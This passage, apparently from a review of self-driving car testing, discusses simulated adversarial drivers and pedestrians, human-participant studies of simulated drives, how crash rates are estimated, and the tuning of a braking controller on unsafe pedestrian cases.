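the minimum over u₁ of the maximum over u₀ of ‖p₀(T) − p₁(T)‖²,

where u₀ stands for the tested car's accelerations, and p₀ and p₁ are the positions of the tested car and the attacker. T is the earliest time by which the attacker can be certain of coming within a set distance c, whatever the other driver does.

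If no such time exists within two seconds, the attacker assumes that the tested car will continue with its current acceleration and steering, and heads for where the car will be. It tries to minimise the sum, over the coming steps, of

(distance ahead or behind)² + 100 × (distance to the side)²,

plus small terms for differences in speed and direction. Being one metre off to the side costs as much as being ten metres too far ahead, so the attacker gives priority to lining up with the car. Limits on speed, acceleration and road position keep it within the traffic rules and prevent it from simply ramming the car from behind in its own lane.

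The value of c affects how dangerous the attack is. The cars are five metres long, so if positions refer to their centres, c = 7 leaves two metres between bumpers when one car is directly behind the other. At this setting, the attacker forced a simulated driver into a crash. With c = 12, it switched to the close-range plan two seconds earlier but caused no crash, partly because a wider gap was enough to meet its goal.

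The guarantee that the attacker can get close to the tested car also assumes that the car can accelerate at no more than 0.67 m/s² and brake at no more than 1.7 m/s². In the run without a crash, the simulated driver accelerated at 2.6 m/s² during a lane change. Real drivers can brake several times as hard as the assumed limit, so the guarantee does not cover a person who reacts strongly.

Capito and colleagues then had a person drive in the CARLA simulator. They report that the attacker provoked near collisions without advance information about how the person would drive. But they don't say how many people took part, how many runs there were or how often near collisions occurred. The experiment shows that the attacker can respond to a human driver in real time, but not whether people handle the attack better than software does.

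To find that out, testers would have to run many drivers and the software from the same starting positions. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the attacker adapts to whoever is driving. A driver who brakes early will face a different attack from one who changes lanes.

On public roads, the person in the tested car is often a safety driver who takes over when the software makes a mistake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, warn that these drivers may become less effective as the software improves. They rarely need to intervene, so their attention drifts. Developers also hear about and repair the faults that drivers notice most easily, so the remaining faults are harder for people to catch. Fewer interventions could therefore mean that the car is safer or that the driver is missing more faults.

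### Judging whether a simulated test is safe

A simulated test needs a rule for deciding when the car has failed. Under one common rule, the *out-of-bounds metric*, a car fails if it leaves its lane, so a car that runs a red light without leaving its lane passes. Birchler, Kombarabettu Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, asked 50 people to judge such tests.

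Participants watched an automated car drive in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. They saw it on an ordinary screen and through a virtual reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. In each setting, they rated the safety of one drive on an empty road and one with obstacles, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Later, in CARLA, they could control the car's speed from a keyboard while the software steered.

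People generally agreed with the lane rule, rating drives that passed as safer than those that failed. Obstacles made failed drives seem significantly less safe but made no significant difference to how safe passing drives seemed. The rule doesn't account for obstacles, so a drive gets the same result whether the car drifts onto empty grass or into a barrier. The headset made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.16).

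Participants felt safer when they could control the speed (p = 0.013), although the software still steered and some of the cars still crashed. A feeling of safety is therefore a poor substitute for a crash rate, but it may help predict whether people will accept a car. Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the tests 17% more realistic than older participants did.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the statistical test treats ratings from the same person as independent. Participants also went through the steps in a set order, with speed control near the end, so practice could explain some of its effect. Birchler and colleagues recruited mainly from academic computer science, and their participants rated only two road layouts. The study shows that people consider dangers that the lane rule doesn't cover, but not how often their judgments would differ from the rule's result across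 thousands of different tests.

When participants explained their realism ratings, 32 of their 46 comments on the scenery and the look of the cars were favourable. But 14 of the 25 comments on the placement and number of objects in traffic were critical, as were 6 of the 10 on traffic rules and sensible driving. A simulation can evidently look convincing while its traffic behaves strangely. High plausibility ratings for generated scenes, such as those that drivers gave ScenGE's videos, may therefore partly reflect good graphics.

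### Participants compared with trained attackers

The table compares people who play the other road users with attackers that learn to make a car fail.

| | Human participants | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Usually to cross, merge or overtake safely | To make the system under test fail |
| Adaptation | Within a session, differently from person to person | Over many training runs, often against one system |
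| Repeatability | The same person may act differently next time | Exact, if the tester fixes the starting position and random seed |
| Sample size | Dozens of people, each with a few dozen runs at most | Thousands or millions of runs |
| Permissible danger | Simulators and virtual traffic | Any crash in simulation, and dummies or virtual cars on a track |
| Failure rate | Far too few runs for rare crashes | Possible if the tester knows how likely each attack is in the test and on the road |

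Participants can attack deliberately if testers ask them to, and a skilled person can be very good at it, as the Go expert who beat KataGo showed. TRL suggests that testers could tell future participants to attempt the difficult overtaking manoeuvre. That would produce more data on how people carry it out, but the tests would no longer show how often people choose to attempt it.

Tests with participants alone cover too few miles to measure a crash rate. TRL's 360 overtaking drives, on a 0.6-mile route, covered at most about 216 miles, not counting repeats. At the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.0006. Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows the probability that a particular person would pull out at a particular moment.

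A few dozen participants are also unlikely to come across a fault that needs an unusual combination of positions, such as the one that made Autoware stop permanently in a roundabout. An attacker can try such combinations all night. But it has no expectations about how a car should behave, so it would never reveal that people find the car's behavior hard to interpret. An attacker trained only to cause crashes also wouldn't reveal that people keep out of the car's way.

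Simulator results could be biased in either direction. Some participants may accept a smaller gap than they would on the road because a mistake can't injure them, while others may drive more carefully than usual because researchers are watching. TRL mentions both the artificial surroundings and the effect of being observed as possible sources of bias. A gap of 4.42 seconds in a simulator is therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting the gap the same person would accept in front of a real car.

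Simulators also limit how long people can take part. TRL kept its drives to one or two minutes to reduce simulator sickness, and participants in Scarì and colleagues' study reported that the headsets tired them. Neither study could have kept people in hostile traffic for the hours that an attacker can spend targeting a single car.

### When road users change their habits

People may treat automated cars differently once they know them well. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a poll by the London School of Economics, the tyre company Goodyear and several universities, which found that drivers would "bully" automated cars because they consider the cars cautious and law-abiding. People may not act as they expect to, but Scarì and colleagues list several field and simulator experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them.

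Bloomfield and colleagues warn that models of driver behaviour may go out of date as people adapt. Estimated crash rates would then be affected too. In the earlier cut-in example, drivers cut in once in 10,000 opportunities, and the automated car had 2 crashes per million. If drivers learned that the car always gives way and started to cut in three times as often, the crash rate would rise to 6 per million with the same software, assuming the new cut-ins were no tighter than the old ones.

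The tester doesn't need to repeat the attacks to work this out. The attacker cut in with probability 0.1 and caused 20 crashes in 10,000 tests. Each crash now gets a weight of 0.0003 / 0.1 = 0.003 instead of 0.001, and the new estimate is

20 × 0.003 / 10,000 = 6 per million.

The hostile tests produce the crashes, but testers need data from people to estimate the new frequency of cut-ins. They could use new recordings of traffic in cities where automated cars are common, or study participants who have shared the road with such cars for some time. If drivers also start cutting in at closer range than in the old recordings, new weights won't be enough, and the testers will need new attacks.

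### A simulated pedestrian who sometimes hesitates

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) tried to combine human variety with the large number of runs that simulation allows. They used an existing pedestrian model, COMMOTIONS, which represents how a person perceives an approaching car, decides whether to cross and then moves. Each simulated person has their own set of parameters, so some walk more slowly or cross more cautiously than others. Perception and decision-making also vary randomly, so the same person may cross in one run and wait in the next.

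Other researchers have trained simulated pedestrians to be hit, and one such method is called the "suicidal pedestrian". Such a pedestrian may learn to walk into a stopped car, as the pedestrians in adaptive stress testing did. The COMMOTIONS pedestrian's only goal is to cross the road. The tester makes the encounter dangerous by choosing which individual crosses and how far away the car is when that person appears.

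Wang and colleagues measured danger by *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user passing the point where their paths cross and the other passing it. If a pedestrian clears the point and the car arrives 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. At the test speed of 30 km/h, the car covers 12.5 metres in that time. They counted anything below 1.5 seconds as unsafe. For each individual p, the search looked for

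the minimum of PET(p, t) for t between 6 and 18 seconds,

where PET is the post-encroachment time and t is how long the car would take to reach the crossing at its current speed.

Before running the search, the researchers compared their human-like pedestrian model with CARLA's built-in pedestrian, which heads for its destination without deciding whether it is safe to cross. They tested each pedestrian with cars driven by CARLA's simple controller and by Autoware, with 20 runs at each of four starting times. The built-in pedestrian had several collisions and the human-like one had none. The human-like pedestrian crossed ahead of the car about 10% of the time when the car was 6 seconds away and nearly always when it was 18 seconds away, which is consistent with studies of real pedestrians. The built-in pedestrian showed no clear trend. With CARLA's controller and a 6-second start, the built-in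 pedestrian made the car brake sharply in over 80% of runs, while the human-like pedestrian did so in under 20% at every starting time.

The human-like pedestrian had no collisions in 160 runs, but under the 3/n rule its collision rate could still be as high as 1.9%. The built-in pedestrian model is also easy to improve on, since it makes no crossing decisions.

In the search, 8 of 100 simulated individuals had a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds, mostly when the car started 6 to 10 seconds away. Even these eight crossed safely in some runs with the same timing. Danger therefore depended on both the person and the moment, and a tester who simulated only an average pedestrian might never have seen an unsafe crossing.

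The program kept the worst of 60 attempts for each person, so the 8% isn't a failure rate. If someone had a 1% chance of an unsafe crossing on every attempt, the search would find at least one 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The program also looked for dangerous starting times instead of drawing them from real traffic.

### Adjusting the car's brakes

Wang and colleagues then used the eight unsafe cases to adjust CARLA's controller, which stops for a pedestrian within a set braking distance. They looked for the distance that delayed the car least while keeping post-encroachment time at or above 1.5 seconds and braking at or below 2.5 m/s² in every case. Stopping from 30 km/h at that braking limit takes about 14 metres (8.33² / (2 × 2.5)), so with a shorter braking distance the car has to brake harder to stop completely.

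For comparison, they repeated the adjustment with the same number of randomly chosen human-like cases, and again with a rule-based jaywalker that can dash into the road, freeze halfway across or turn back. They tested every version of the controller on the 100 individuals, using the most dangerous starting time the search had found for each.

| Controller adjusted on | Mean post-encroachment time | Lowest post-encroachment time | Runs with sharp braking | Average time lost |
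|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original setting) | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Unsafe human-like cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The version adjusted on unsafe human-like cases eliminated all the unsafe crossings and had less than half as many instances of sharp braking as the jaywalker version. Wang and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour made the car too cautious. The car braked more than necessary for the human-like pedestrians, but the difference in lost time was only a fifth of a second per crossing.

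The comparison also favours the human-like cases. The eight cases used to adjust the controller were among the 100 used to test it, so the lowest post-encroachment time partly reflects cases the controller had already been adjusted to handle. The jaywalker version kept the post-encroachment time above 1.5 seconds in every crossing without that advantage. A fairer test would use 100 new individuals and repeat each crossing several times, since the lowest value can vary considerably between sets of random runs.

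The jaywalker follows hand-written rules, and Wang and colleagues didn't adjust the controller against a pedestrian trained to be hit. Their results suggest that unrealistic behaviour can make a car overcautious, but don't measure how much harm a trained attacker would do.

Wang and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. It covers one pedestrian and one car at a zebra crossing, with nothing blocking the view. They adjusted one setting on a controller that doesn't actively give way to pedestrians, and used Autoware only in the initial comparison. The pedestrian model leaves out groups, eye contact and cultural differences. It is therefore unknown whether the method would find faults in a good commercial system, or whether fixing them would make that system safer on a busy street.

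To estimate a crash rate, testers would also need to know how common each simulated individual is among real pedestrians and how often people step out at each distance from a car. Part of the evidence for the model comes from an experiment in which pedestrians and drivers met in linked simulators. If people take different risks when a car can't hurt them, the model may reproduce that behaviour. Comparing the model's crossings with recordings of people crossing in front of real automated cars would test this, and repeating the comparison after a few years would show whether pedestrians' habits had changed.
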